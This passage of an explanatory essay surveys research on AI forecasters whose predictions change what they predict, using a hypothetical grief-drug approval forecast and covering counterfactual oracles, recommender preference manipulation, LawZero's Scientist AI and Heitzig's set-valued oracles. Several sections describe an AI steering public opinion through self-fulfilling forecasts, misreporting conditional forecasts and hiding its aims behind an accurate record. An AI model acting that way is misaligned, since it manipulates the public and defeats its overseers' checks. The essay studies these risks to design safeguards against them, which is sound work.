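Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the scoring method on a simple neural network that had to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. When an erasure occurred, company number i earned 26 − i, so profits ranged from 25 down to 0. When the public saw the forecast, a company earned 70% of what it would otherwise have earned plus 60% of the forecast. So if a company would otherwise have earned 6 and the network forecast 6, the company earned 7.8.

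The network learned only from erasures, and its error in those cases fell to zero. Its error stayed above zero in the public cases because it kept forecasting 6 for a company that then earned 7.8. Under the experiment's formula, even a perfect counterfactual forecaster would have a mean squared error of about 19 in the public cases.

A network that learned from the public cases would have forecast 10.5 for the same company. That forecast comes true, since 70% of 6 plus 60% of 10.5 is 10.5. The network's public record would have been perfect, and it would have raised the company's profit by 4.5 instead of 1.8. Anyone who judged the two networks by their public records would have preferred the one that influenced profit more.

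The experiment confirms that the scoring works in a simple setting. It hardly tests resistance to manipulation, because a network that small could not have planned any. The experimenters could also generate as many erasures as they liked, without waiting for the results.

In *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, Holtman (2021) proposed a version that never erases a real answer. The AI uses what it has learned about the world to build a model in which people always see a blank screen, and it gives the answer that would be most accurate in that model. But real people always get an answer, so the AI has no record of how they behave without one. It could look for past occasions when people received an answer to an unrelated question, which would have told them as little as a blank screen. Otherwise its operators would have to go back to occasionally erasing real answers.

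A more recent proposal depends less on rewards. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) describe a "Scientist AI" that would build theories of cause and effect and calculate probabilities from them, without goals of its own. Users could ask it about hypothetical situations, possibly including one where nobody reads the forecast. Ideally, each question would have a single correct probability, so the AI could not choose an answer based on its effects. Bengio and colleagues expect a real system only to approximate this.

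### Judging actions by the values people would have had

Erasure deals with what people read, but an AI can also change their values through its actions. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) studies the software that decides which videos or posts a user sees. A recommender optimized for long-term engagement can increase it by shifting users toward tastes that are easier to satisfy. The paper proposes comparing such changes with "natural preference shifts", those that would have occurred without the recommender's influence.

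Ideally, these would be the shifts of a user who could see and absorb everything available and was free to develop in any direction. No such user exists, so Carroll and colleagues substituted users who see a random selection, which still influences people but isn't chosen to push them in a particular direction.

They first train a model on records of past use to predict how preferences respond to what people see. They then simulate the same users with the proposed recommender and with the random one, and estimate how much users with the natural preferences would have valued the items that the proposed recommender led people to choose. During training, they add this estimate to the recommender's reward, together with a similar measure for the users' initial preferences.

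In the simulation, a recommender trained by reinforcement learning on engagement alone scored 7.49 for engagement but −1.09 by natural preferences. With the added terms, engagement fell to 5.28 and the score by natural preferences rose to 4.57. The simulated users came from an economic model, in a setting that Carroll and colleagues designed so that manipulation would be rewarded. The result is some evidence that the penalty can work, but not that real recommenders manipulate people to this degree.

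Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) generalized the comparison in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. They define an AI as influencing people's values if those values develop differently than they would have if the AI had done nothing. They considered an AI that tries to satisfy the values people would naturally have had, and found two weaknesses. The AI gets no credit for helping people toward better values than they would have reached alone, and it may still change people. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though he does nothing about it and would hate the life. An AI that serves this natural ambition encourages him to write, and he then becomes someone who wishes it hadn't. Carroll and colleagues also tried forbidding all influence, but in most of their examples this ruled out every AI except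 one that did nothing.

This standard is hard to apply to the grief treatment. If the AI had done nothing, there would be no treatment, and adults would have views about mourning but no verdict on the pills. An interviewer could describe the pills and ask for their verdict, but people may judge a description differently from a drug that a neighbour has taken.

The counterfactual oracle has the opposite problem. It removes the forecast's effect, but the treatment is still in the hospitals, so the 45% is the verdict of people whose lives the AI has already changed by inventing the treatment. The AI might also have discarded fifty other treatments before offering this one. Even a correct counterfactual forecast includes the effect of the AI choosing what people would have to judge.

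### A forecast about a world the reader is not in

If the AI publishes its counterfactual forecast of 45% in Case B, approval falls to 37.5%. In a country with 50 million adults, that is 3.75 million fewer people approving than if the AI had published no forecast.

Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, thinks the question itself is flawed. Someone who asks an oracle what would happen if nobody learned the answer already knows that the condition will be false, because they intend to read the answer. If the outcome depends on what people believe, he writes, the counterfactual answer "describes the wrong world". He adds that people consult oracles because they want the answer to influence what they do, so a method that assumes no influence leaves out their reason for asking.

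This objection is strong when readers use the forecast to make plans. A hospital manager ordering the drug needs to know what share of people will accept it after newspapers print the forecast. That share is 37.5%, so a manager who relies on the published 45% will order too much.

This objection is weaker when the question is whether the forecast has changed anything. In Case B, a forecast of 80% comes true, and only a comparison with the baseline shows that the forecast raised approval by 35 points. The counterfactual forecast can therefore serve as a reference point for an auditor or a legislature, even if it is a poor guide for the manager. Heitzig seems to need such a reference point too. In his proposal, the oracle reports a set of values instead of one number, and the set always contains the outcome that would follow if the oracle declined to answer.

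Some questions also have the same answer whether or not the AI announces a forecast. Armstrong and O'Rourke call a question "top answer preserving" if announcing an answer does not change which answer is best. Suppose the question in Case A is only whether most adults will approve. The baseline is 60%, and 62% approve after the AI announces that figure, so "yes" is correct either way. They regard a question as worst when the oracle can make an unlikely outcome likely just by naming it. Case B fits that description because a majority approves after a forecast of 80% but not without one.

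### One forecast for each action

Conditional forecasts are already common. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change issues a separate prediction of global temperature for each scenario of future emissions. In *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) worked out when this format guarantees that a correct forecast exists.

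Their example is a forecast of Covid-19 cases. Policy makers impose social distancing if the forecast probability of many cases is above one half, and otherwise do nothing. Distancing always keeps cases low, and without it there are always many. The forecaster then cannot be right with a single number:

| Forecast | Policy makers' response | Cases | Was the forecast correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of many cases above 50% | Distancing | Few | No |
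| Probability of many cases 50% or less | None | Many | No |
| Many cases without distancing, few with it | Distancing | Few | Yes |

The last row is a conditional forecast, which predicts the number of cases for each action. Policy makers choose the action with fewer predicted cases, and the prediction for that action comes true. The prediction for doing nothing is also correct, since there would have been many cases if they had done nothing. Boeken and colleagues mention that one forecasting study in Germany and Poland avoided the problem by forecasting only a short time ahead, before new restrictions could make much difference. That approach would not help with a verdict five years away.

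The property that makes the conditional forecast work is forecast-invariance. Let Y be the outcome, A the action and F the forecast. The outcome given the action is forecast-invariant if

P(Y | A, do(F)) = P(Y | A)

The term do(F) means that someone sets the forecast to F regardless of the circumstances. The equation means that once the action is known, the forecast makes no further difference to the probability of the outcome. In the Covid example, distancing produces few cases whatever anyone predicted.

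Conditional forecasts can help when more than one forecast would come true, as well as when none would. Suppose 65% of adults would come to approve of the grief treatment if hospitals offered it widely, and 30% would if it stayed in a small trial. Suppose also that hospitals offer it widely whenever the AI forecasts at least 50% approval, and that the public never hears the forecast. A forecast of 65% would then come true, and so would a forecast of 30%, so the AI would decide whether hospitals offer the treatment widely by choosing which forecast to give. If it reports both figures with their conditions, the hospitals have to make that decision themselves.

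They still depend on the AI to report both figures honestly. Boeken and colleagues imagine a traffic forecaster who finds Route A hard to predict and falsely announces a terrible jam there. Drivers take Route B, where the forecast is accurate, and nobody checks the false one. Hudson (2024) likewise notes in *Joint Scoring Rules* that a predictor can influence which action people take by misreporting some of its conditional forecasts.

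### The effect of hearing what others will think

Boeken and colleagues prove that the guarantee of a correct conditional forecast depends on every causal path from the forecast to the outcome passing through the action. If the causal graph contains a path that bypasses the action, the world could work in a way that is consistent with the graph but makes every conditional forecast incorrect. A correct forecast may still exist in a particular case, as in Case A, but the conditional format no longer guarantees one. They concede that forecast-invariance may be hard to justify in practice.

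A Covid forecast plausibly affects infections only through what people do, because a virus does not respond to predictions. A forecast of a moral verdict can also affect the verdict directly. When a newspaper reports that 65% would approve if hospitals offered the treatment, its readers learn something about their neighbours and may change their minds before any hospital acts. Conditioning on the hospitals' decision removes the forecast's effect through that decision, but not this direct effect.

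Suppose the hospitals offer the treatment widely, and the public then reacts to the published figure as in Case C. Then no single figure for wide adoption can be correct, even though the forecast already accounts for the adoption.

The AI could include what people hear among the conditions of its forecast. For Case C it would then report that 60% will approve if the announced figure is below 50%, and that 40% will approve otherwise. This describes the reaction curve correctly, and a researcher could use it privately. But the curve only covers how people react to a single figure, not how they would react if newspapers printed the whole description. The description also doesn't settle which figure the AI ought to announce.

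### Finding people who have not heard a forecast

Both methods need evidence about how people behave when forecasts are missing or different, and ordinary records may not contain it. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang, 2022) explains that a model usually calculates its prediction from the same facts that affect the outcome. If the AI always forecasts high approval for painless treatments, and people do approve of them, the records cannot show how much of the approval came from the forecast.

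They identify three situations in which researchers can separate the two effects. The predictions may contain some randomness, the deployed model may have far more adjustable parameters than the task needs, or it may give only a limited set of outputs. As an example of limited outputs, suppose the AI rounds its forecasts to the nearest ten points. Two very similar treatments with forecasts of 64% and 66% would appear in the newspapers as 60% and 70%, and a large difference in their verdicts would probably be due to the announcement. In all three situations, somebody must have recorded the predictions when collecting the data. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner also regard separating the two effects as an important practical obstacle.

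Researchers can measure the effect of publishing forecasts by erasing some at random, but this requires many verdicts. If baseline approval varies across treatments with a standard deviation of 15 points, they would need about 63 treatments with published forecasts and 63 with erased ones to have an 80% chance of detecting a 7.5-point effect at the 5% significance level. Each verdict takes five years. They could get more data from each treatment by publishing its forecast in some towns and erasing it in others, but people in neighboring towns read the same websites, so the forecast could still reach the towns where it was erased.

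Erasures also become less informative as forecasts become routine. If an AI has published figures for forty other treatments, adults can guess roughly what the missing figure would have been. Competing companies may publish their own forecasts, which would unintentionally break Armstrong and O'Rourke's rule against consulting a second oracle. And people who are used to checking a forecast before deciding may take its absence as a sign that something is wrong with the treatment. The automatic system would still record a verdict and score the AI on it, but that verdict would come from people reacting to a missing forecast rather than from people who had never relied on one.

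## The view that the AI may influence people but must not choose how

Heitzig accepts that forecasts influence people, since people consult forecasters in order to be influenced, but he worries about the forecaster's freedom to choose how. In Case B, an AI that must publish a correct figure can publish 20%, 50% or 80%, and nothing in the question determines which. Whatever process inside the AI selects the figure therefore also determines how the country judges the treatment.

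The AI might publish the first solution its software finds, or, if it is capable enough, it could come to prefer some outcomes to others, for instance because they make people easier to predict. It could act on that preference for years without publishing a false figure. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* raised this possibility in 2025, describing a predictor "effectively getting to freely choose" among self-fulfilling prophecies. It proposed asking the predictor about a world in which the answer has no effect. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) instead have the AI forecast the world in which people do read the answer, but do not let it choose which of several correct answers they read.

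### A predictor with nothing to gain

The design comes from LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal, and develops the Scientist AI proposed in 2025. Its two main parts are the Predictor, a neural network that estimates probabilities, and the Scaffold, a program around the Predictor that decides what to publish.

The Predictor learns from a fixed collection of records. In principle, it starts with a very wide range of theories about what causes what, favours the simpler ones, and then gives more weight to those that explain the records well. Its answer to a question is the weighted average of what the theories imply, which statisticians call a Bayesian posterior. This answer depends only on the records and the starting weights, so in principle the Predictor has nothing to choose.

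Nothing that happens after the AI publishes an answer affects this training. Bengio and colleagues forbid any signal that rewards, penalizes, ranks or selects a version of the Predictor because of the real or predicted consequences of its answers. Suppose a developer trains two versions, publishes forecasts from both for some years, and keeps the one whose forecasts came true more often. The rule forbids this too, because the developer may have selected the version that was better at moving people toward its forecasts, even though neither version received a reward. The developer may still add the observed verdicts to the records for a later training run, where they are facts to explain like any others.

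Bengio and colleagues also define mathematically what it means for a predictor to have no preference about the future. If we swap the labels of two futures everywhere, and the two were equally likely given the starting weights and the past, a predictor without preferences must give the same answers with the labels swapped. In one of their examples, a number starts at zero and goes up or down by one at each step. If the AI announces a chance between 25% and 75% that the number will go up, that becomes the actual chance, so the AI could push the number in either direction. The definition rules out an AI that steers toward +10 from above and below, because swapping up and down would turn it into one that steers toward −10. It does not rule out steering toward zero, which stays the same after the swap.

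The definition gives moral verdicts limited protection because it places few constraints on outcomes that the records already distinguish. Approval and disapproval of the grief treatment are not interchangeable in the way that up and down are, since the records contain much human opinion about mourning that makes one more likely than the other.

LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) summarizes a safety theorem according to which, under stated conditions, training is extremely unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. The reasoning is that serious harm would require many coordinated errors, which training does not encourage. In an example with a mental-health chatbot, the Predictor would have to approve 100 harmful messages to each of 100 users. If one predictor in a hundred made any given error, and the errors were independent, the proportion making all 10,000 would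 be 10 to the power of −20,000.

Case B needs no such coordination. Publishing a single number can move approval by tens of points, and the Predictor can be completely honest about what would follow each number it might publish. So the theorem does little to settle which number the AI should publish.

### Recording that someone said it

Much of what the Predictor learns from is human writing, which is full of claims that nobody can verify. Before training, a separate process turns most of these claims into records of who made them. "Red is the best color" and "torture is wrong" each become a record that a particular person said so. Everyone can accept such a record, including philosophers who think that moral statements are neither true nor false. The process keeps the plain factual form for measurements, results of computations and proofs. According to *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson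 and colleagues, 2026), if someone flooded the internet with pages saying the Earth is flat, a system trained this way would learn more about the people who say so without necessarily treating the claim as true.

This works well for forecasting verdicts. "In five years, 70% of adults will call the treatment acceptable" is a claim about what people will say, and it is true or false whatever one thinks about morality. The AI can estimate its probability without deciding whether the treatment is acceptable. Bengio and colleagues say that even if moral claims do have truth values, their system is not guaranteed to find them.

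The design may not be able to avoid the moral question altogether. For each recorded claim, the Predictor must also consider whether the claim is true, which is how it can learn that people say the Earth orbits the Sun partly because it does. If it does the same with "the treatment is wrong", it assumes there is a fact for people to discover, whereas treating that sentence like the one about red assumes there is only a preference. The two assumptions could lead to different forecasts, since an AI that assumes people are gradually discovering a moral fact may expect opinion to keep moving in one direction.

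### Choosing among answers that would all come true

When the public will hear the forecast, the Predictor estimates what share of people would approve if the AI announced 20%, what share would approve if it announced 21%, and so on. Together, these estimates form the reaction curve.

The Predictor treats each announcement as an intervention, meaning something a person sets from outside. Otherwise it might infer that an AI announces 80% only when a treatment is popular, and take its own announcement as evidence that the treatment is popular. As an intervention, the announcement can change the Predictor's estimate of what will happen but not of what has already happened. Each hypothetical question then has one correct answer, so the Predictor still has nothing to choose.

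The Scaffold looks for a figure q that satisfies

q = Q(y | x, do(announce q))

Here Q is the Predictor's estimate of how likely y is, given the facts x. For a share of adults, the condition is g(p) = p. If no figure satisfies it, the Scaffold can publish the one that comes closest, which is 50% in Case C. If several figures satisfy it, the Scaffold has to choose among them by explicit criteria that people can audit.

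Bengio and colleagues list some acceptable criteria, including how closely a figure satisfies the condition, how well calibrated the Predictor is on its records, its results on fixed tests, and the predicted probability of harm. Most of these cannot help in Case B, because all three figures satisfy the condition exactly and come from the same Predictor, with the same calibration and test results. That seems to leave only predicted harm. In a footnote, Fornasiere and colleagues also suggest choosing the answer that "commits the least about the future", but they do not define this further. If it means leaving each adult's verdict as uncertain as possible, it selects 50%.

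All this depends on the Predictor getting the hypothetical answers right, which Fornasiere and colleagues call an open problem. Heitzig explains that this is difficult partly because the public hears only the forecast the AI publishes, so the result tests only one point on the curve. If the AI announces 20% and 20% approve, nobody learns whether 80% would have approved after a forecast of 80%.

### Answering with a set of figures

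Heitzig proposes to remove the choice by having the AI report a set of figures. Let f(C) be the share who approve after the AI announces C. If C contains only one figure p, f(C) is g(p). If C is empty, the AI has declined to answer, and he treats the resulting share as the baseline.

Requiring only that approval fall somewhere in the announced set, so that f(C) belongs to C, is too weak. The set of all shares from 0% to 100% always passes, and so do the set containing only 20% and the set containing only 80%, so the AI would still have to choose among them. The requirement also doesn't account for readers who narrow the answer down. If the AI announces that approval will be either 20% or 45%, and a newspaper prints only the higher figure, approval is 37.5%, which was not in the set.

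His stronger requirement is

C = {f(C′) : C′ ⊆ C}

The expression on the right covers every subset C′ of C that a reader might act on as if it were the whole answer. The answer must include every figure that some way of narrowing it would produce, and no other figures.

Call the right-hand side F(C). To calculate it, the AI takes a set, considers each of its subsets as a possible announcement, and collects the results. If someone adds figures to C, all the old subsets remain and new ones appear, so F(C) can grow but not shrink. A theorem by Bronisław Knaster and Alfred Tarski shows that any operation with this property has a smallest fixed point, meaning a smallest set for which F(C) = C. The proof is short:

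1. Call a set safe if F(C) ⊆ C, so that no way of narrowing it leads to a result outside it. The set of all shares from 0% to 100% is safe, so there is at least one.
2. Let M contain the figures that belong to every safe set. Any subset of M is also a subset of every safe set, so its result belongs to every safe set, and therefore to M. This means that F(M) ⊆ M.
3. Apply F to both sides. Then F(F(M)) ⊆ F(M), so F(M) is itself safe and must contain M. Since each contains the other, F(M) = M.

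Any other solution is also a safe set and so contains M, which makes M the smallest solution. M is never empty, because declining to answer is always possible and the baseline therefore belongs to every solution. If forecasts don't affect people, M contains only the correct figure.

Unlike the 1954 arguments, this proof does not require the reaction to be continuous. It also leaves the AI nothing to choose, because there is only one smallest set. In Heitzig's version of the LawZero design, the neural network would estimate f for hypothetical announcements, and a separate search would find the set. Training would grade the network only on the accuracy of its estimates and give it no signal about which set the search selected.

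### From the baseline to an equilibrium

The smallest set can be a scattered list of figures, which would be awkward to publish, so Heitzig also considers answers that must be intervals. F then fills any gaps between the results it collects. Here he assumes "no overshoot", meaning that announcing a range never leads to higher or lower approval than the individual figures in it could have produced. He proves that if the reaction curve also has no jumps and never slopes downward, the smallest interval runs from the baseline to the self-consistent figure that repeated correction would reach from there.

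The curve in Case B has no jumps and never slopes downward. Declining to answer leads to 45% approval, so the interval must contain 45%. Announcing 45% would lead to 37.5% approval, so the interval must also contain 37.5%, and every later figure as repeated corrections bring the forecast down toward 20%.

Assuming no overshoot, the answer is therefore 20% to 45%. If a newspaper reports "as few as 20%", 20% approve. If it reports the midpoint, 32.5%, about 23% approve. If it reports "up to 45%", 37.5% approve. All these results lie within the interval. No way of reading the forecast would produce a figure between 37.5% and 45%, and those figures are included only because an interval cannot have gaps.

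Heitzig also defines an even-handed answer as the smallest range that contains the baseline and every self-consistent single figure. In Case B, this range is 20% to 80%.

For Case A, the smallest interval is 60% to 62.5%. Case C also has a smallest interval, even though its curve jumps downward and so does not meet the conditions of the interval theorem. If the baseline is between 40% and 60% and there is no overshoot, that interval is 40% to 60%. Approval will then fall within the announced range, although no single figure could have been correct.

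Real people may not satisfy the no-overshoot condition, and Heitzig's own numerical example violates it. In the example, a founder asks how likely her company is to succeed, and forecasts of 10%, 80% and 90% would each come true. A vague answer unsettles her and pulls the chance back toward a baseline of 40%. When answers did not have to be intervals, the smallest set contained everything from 10% to about 26%, plus scattered values up to 40%.

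Something similar might happen with the grief treatment if people took a range to mean that the AI did not know, and judged the treatment as if they had heard no forecast. The interval in Case B would still be correct, because it contains the baseline. It would be wrong if people took the range as a sign that the treatment was scandalous and approval fell to 15%. A wider interval would then be correct, but the AI could find it only by predicting that reaction.

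### Three senses of "unbiased"

Heitzig distinguishes three senses in which a forecast could be unbiased. A rule is agency-neutral if it fully determines the answer, leaving the AI nothing to choose. He regards this as the property that safety requires. A rule is value-symmetric if it treats high and low figures alike. For example, if a value-symmetric rule gave 20% to 45% as the share of adults who would approve of the treatment, it would give 55% to 80% as the share who would call it unacceptable. An answer is even-handed if it includes every self-consistent figure.

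The interval from 20% to 45% is agency-neutral and value-symmetric, but it is not even-handed because it leaves out 50% and 80%. Heitzig defends the omission by arguing that someone who starts from the baseline and keeps correcting the forecast will never reach those figures. This is a good reason if a population actually goes through such corrections, but it is less persuasive when the AI publishes only once, since a single announcement of 80% would come true just as reliably as one of 20%.

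A value-symmetric rule does not favour either side in advance, but in Case B it still strengthens whichever side was ahead at the baseline. The whole interval from 20% to 45% is below half, so anyone who reads it learns that most people will disapprove. Approval then falls from 45% to somewhere between 20% and 37.5%.

### Who writes the rule

Any rule that always gives exactly one answer has agency neutrality, including rules that hardly anyone would call neutral. The table shows what several such rules would do in Case B.

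| Rule | Forecast | Approval afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Publish the lowest self-consistent figure | 20% | 20% |
| Publish the self-consistent figure closest to the baseline | 50% | 50% |
| Publish the highest self-consistent figure | 80% | 80% |
| Publish the smallest interval | 20% to 45% | Between 20% and 37.5% |
| Publish the even-handed interval | 20% to 80% | Between 20% and 80% |

A developer could write down any of these rules in advance and let others audit it. None of them would give the AI any discretion, but the country's verdict could still be anything from 20% to 80% approval, depending on which rule the developer chose. Value symmetry rules out always publishing the lowest or the highest figure, but it allows the other three rules. Heitzig accepts that the choice between the smallest and the even-handed answer is "a real modelling decision", and leaves open which is better.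 Another choice is whether the answer must be an interval or can be a set with gaps.

One can reply that the timing of the choice matters. A developer who adopts a rule before knowing which treatments the AI will invent will find it hard to aim the rule at any one of them. This is a good defence against an AI with hidden goals, and against a developer who wants a particular verdict on grief. It is a weaker defence against a bias the developer could foresee. If new medical practices usually start with less than half the public in favour, a developer who adopts the smallest interval can expect it to reduce support for many of them further.

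The rule also needs a baseline, and it is as sensitive to small errors in the baseline as repeated correction is. If the AI estimates the baseline in Case B as 51% instead of 45%, the smallest interval becomes 51% to 80%, which does not overlap with the original answer. If the AI publishes this interval, approval will be between 52.5% and 80%, so the forecast will come true and the AI's record will not reveal the mistake. Such mistakes are likely because the baseline depends on how people who are used to the AI's forecasts react when it declines to answer. The even-handed answer is safer in this respect because it is 20% to 80% with either estimate.

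### A range in the newspaper

The even-handed answer avoids some of these problems but gives little information. In Case B, no single forecast can produce less than 15% or more than 85% approval. An interval of 20% to 80% therefore excludes only ten of the seventy possible percentage points, and the hospital manager still doesn't know how much to order.

Heitzig could reply that the range is wide because the verdict depends on what people hear. He proves that his smallest answer covers 0% to 100% only if no narrower set meets his requirement. A legislature could also take a wide range as a warning that the public is undecided and might be swayed by a confident headline.

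But an editor still has to write the headline. "Up to 80% will accept grief drug" and "As few as 20% will accept grief drug" both accurately report the same forecast. In Case B, 80% would approve if the whole country read the first headline, and 20% would approve if it read the second. The forecast is correct either way, as the method guarantees, but the editor has made the choice that the AI was not allowed to make, without written criteria or an audit. The smallest interval gives the editor less power, since no headline based on it could bring approval above 37.5% or below 20%.

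Neither Heitzig nor Bengio and colleagues test how journalists or readers treat such ranges. A defender of the method might argue that many editors choosing separately are less dangerous than one AI choosing for everyone, and that the effects of their headlines may partly cancel out. That seems plausible where the press is varied, but less so where most people get their news from a few sources. The Scaffold would also need changing, because Bengio and colleagues designed it to publish one probability, as Heitzig acknowledges.

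### Harm that depends on the verdict

If the Scaffold must publish a single figure, it can still choose the figure with the lowest predicted probability of harm. Bengio and colleagues leave the definition of harm to human designers and say their work does not settle it.

For some treatments the definition is easy. If a drug sometimes causes liver failure, the Predictor can estimate how many cases would follow each forecast. A forecast of 20% probably leads fewer people to take the drug, so the criterion favours that forecast unless going without the drug is worse. But with the grief treatment, people disagree about whether shortening mourning is itself a harm, and the verdict is largely about that question.

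Suppose the designers define harm as whatever the public will consider harmful. After a forecast of 80%, most people see a short mourning as a relief, so they find little harm in the drug's wide use. After a forecast of 20%, most people see a short mourning as a loss, but they still find little harm because few take the drug. This definition cannot settle which forecast the Scaffold should publish, because each forecast helps create the standard by which it does little harm. The designers could use their own definition instead, but then their opinion of grief would determine which opinion the public comes to hold.

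One way to avoid this circularity is to count only harms that nearly everyone would condemn whatever the forecast, such as deaths or forced treatment. Bengio and colleagues use the idea in a similar way, since their examples include an AI that escapes human oversight and one that causes severe mental illness. But counting only these harms does not help when the candidate forecasts lead to similar numbers of them.

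Another option is to publish nothing. The Scaffold already includes a guardrail that compares the odds of harm if the AI releases an answer with the odds if it withholds it, and blocks the answer if the increase is too large. The guardrail uses the logarithm of the odds, so a rise from 1% to 2% counts about as much as a rise from 33% to 50%. The Predictor can also consider several interpretations of "harm", so that the guardrail withholds an answer when a plausible interpretation makes it dangerous. In Case B, withholding the forecast leaves approval at about 45% if people do not infer anything from the silence. Bengio and colleagues note that their method assumes withholding is the cautious option. Withholding may not be cautious if hospitals must decide without a forecast, or if a less careful company publishes one.

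Heitzig suggests giving the guardrail a range of harm estimates instead of a single one, which would let it publish, withhold or defer. Deferring seems most suitable for the grief treatment, where the estimate of harm changes with the definition. A person or a committee would then have to decide what to publish and give reasons.

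## The view that no forecast in use is neutral and its influence must be justified

On the fifth view, anyone who publishes a forecast or acts on one owes people reasons for its effects, whatever formula produced the figure. Given the reaction curve in Case B, an AI can calculate that a forecast of either 20% or 80% would come true. In a country of 50 million adults, 30 million more people approve of the grief treatment after the higher forecast than after the lower one. A minister who could change that many people's views by choosing between two orders would have to explain the choice. The AI's operator is in much the same position, and can't explain the choice by saying the forecast was accurate, because the other forecast would have been accurate too.

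A forecast is an act in the ordinary sense that someone chose to issue it and could have foreseen that it would affect people. It is easy to claim more than this, and *Performativity Untangled* (2026) notes that scholars have used "performative" to mean many different things. Announcing 80% approval does not make 80% approve in the way that saying "I promise" makes a promise, and in Case A only 66% would.

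The size of that effect varies widely. Van Basshuysen, in *Performative Power in Science*, says it depends on how many people a prediction reaches, whether they accept it, and how relevant it is to them. A figure about mourning needs little defence if only a dozen researchers read it, but much more if it comes from a system most adults trust and appears on every phone in the country.

### Mistakes that come true

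People usually identify bad forecasters by their failed forecasts. King and Mertens argue that self-fulfilling forecasts remove this check. Their example is an imaginary city whose police use software to predict where crime will be high. Nobody notices when an update introduces a bug that makes the predictions essentially random.

Three police captains receive equally worthless predictions of crime hotspots. The first sends extra officers to the hotspots. They record more crime there because there are more of them to see it, so after a month the predictions look accurate and she trusts the software more. The second changes which officers patrol the hotspots but not how many. Her crime figures don't match the predictions, and she starts asking what went wrong. The third keeps officers away from the hotspots to reduce their stress, so few are there to record crime, and she also sees the predictions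 fail. Only the first captain has what King and Mertens call "errors without error signals".

For a public forecast, the reaction curve shows how much of the error signal is missing. If the curve is a straight line with slope s and its self-consistent forecast is p*, the error that people can observe is

p − g(p) = (1 − s)(p − p*)

Suppose a bug makes the AI announce 80% for the grief treatment. In Case A, the slope is 0.2 and p* is 62.5%, so approval is 66%. The forecast was 20 points above the baseline, but the recorded error is only 14 points. In Case B, 80% approve, so the recorded error is zero, although the forecast was 35 points above the baseline. In Case C, 40% approve, and the 40-point error would probably lead someone to check the software.

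The first captain's growing trust is a credibility feedback loop, in which people rely more on a source because of successes that their own reliance produced. With moral forecasts, such a loop could also make the curve steeper, since people who trust a forecaster more are likely to react more to its forecasts. On a straight curve, a forecast ten points away from the self-consistent figure misses by eight points if the slope is 0.2 but by only four if it is 0.6, so the trust that comes from a good record can make later mistakes harder to see.

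King and Mertens also describe a wider loop, in which the predictor learns from outcomes it helped produce, as when the police software trains on crime figures from the neighbourhoods where it sent extra patrols. An AI would make the same mistake if it trained on verdicts without a record of the forecasts it had announced beforehand. If it began with a prejudice about how widows ought to behave, verdicts influenced by its forecasts might appear to confirm that prejudice.

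When tests on a patient in a coma predict a poor outcome, doctors may withdraw life support, and the patient dies. The death matches the prediction, so nobody learns whether the patient might have recovered. Mertens, King and colleagues (2021) argue in *Why all self-fulfilling prophecies matter* that the problem remains even if every such patient would have died anyway, because doctors cannot check this. The same applies if the grief forecast only hurried adults to a verdict they would have reached anyway, because the country can still no longer find out whether the forecaster was any good.

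In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2025), van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues prove that a model can harm a group of patients through the decisions it prompts and still predict well afterwards. They also show that if a model is well calibrated both before and after doctors start using it, it is useless for making decisions, because using it did not change the distribution of outcomes.

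For a single approval share, if p equals the baseline and g(p) = p, then announcing p leaves approval at the baseline. Forecasts that are accurate whether or not people see them should therefore reassure an auditor more than forecasts that are accurate only when people see them. To tell the two apart, the auditor would need some forecasts to be erased at random, as Armstrong and O'Rourke proposed.

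### Who has to answer for the effect

A hidden mistake is also hard to blame on anyone. King and Mertens call it a "process mistake" to treat something as beyond one's influence when it isn't. An AI company that makes this mistake will say it only reported what adults were going to think, and the hospitals will say they only planned for what the company forecast. Neither intended to change the public's view of mourning, and each is puzzled to be asked for a justification. King and Mertens think business practice makes this worse, citing a *Harvard Business Review* article that advises firms to separate their statisticians from the managers who use the results.

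In *We Need to Talk About Self-Fulfilling Predictions*, Khosrowi, Ahlers and van Basshuysen (2025) call on researchers to investigate and manage self-fulfilling effects. They argue that work on algorithmic fairness has focused on bias and discrimination and neglected predictions that steer the world toward particular outcomes. They believe these predictions create new responsibilities for developers, deployers, regulators and policy-makers.

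*Making a Murderer*, an earlier paper by two of them (Khosrowi and van Basshuysen 2023), spells out some of these duties for the risk scores that American courts consult at sentencing. Its argument opens with the example of Terrell, an 18-year-old with no criminal record who is arrested on a drug charge. Software rates him as likely to reoffend, so the judge rules out probation and sends him to prison for five years. Another prisoner blackmails him, he joins a gang for protection, and within six months of his release he kills a man for the gang. The prediction was correct, but Terrell would not have killed anyone if the judge had ignored it.

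Khosrowi and van Basshuysen want developers to provide a conditional prediction for each possible sentence, so that a judge can see whether the risk comes from the defendant or from prison. Judges would then have to consider how their sentences affect the risk, and defendants could challenge a decision if nobody could rule out such effects. Under this proposal, predictions may still have an influence, but people must understand how a tool interacts with the institutions around it so that they can argue about whether that influence is acceptable.

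Khosrowi and van Basshuysen also correct a common way of denying that a forecast influenced a decision. A Wisconsin court that had seen risk scores for a defendant, Eric Loomis, said it would have imposed the same sentence without them. They reply that the court should have asked what sentence it would have imposed if the scores had been different.

The correction matters in Case B. A company that announces 50% can truthfully say that approval ended up only five points above the no-forecast baseline. But if it had announced 80%, approval would have been 80%. Reporting only the five points would conceal most of the company's power over the verdict, because it leaves out how far the company could have moved approval by announcing a different forecast.

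*Self-Fulfillment of Social Science Theories* (2016) argues that it is hard to hold an individual responsible for a theory's moral consequences if people cannot predict them. This defence is reasonable for an economist whose ideas change business practice over several decades, but poor for an operator who has solved g(p) = p, because solving that equation requires an estimate of how people will react. An operator who never estimated that reaction could say it did not know the size of the effect, but would still have to explain why it published a national forecast without checking.

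### Whether people can still change course

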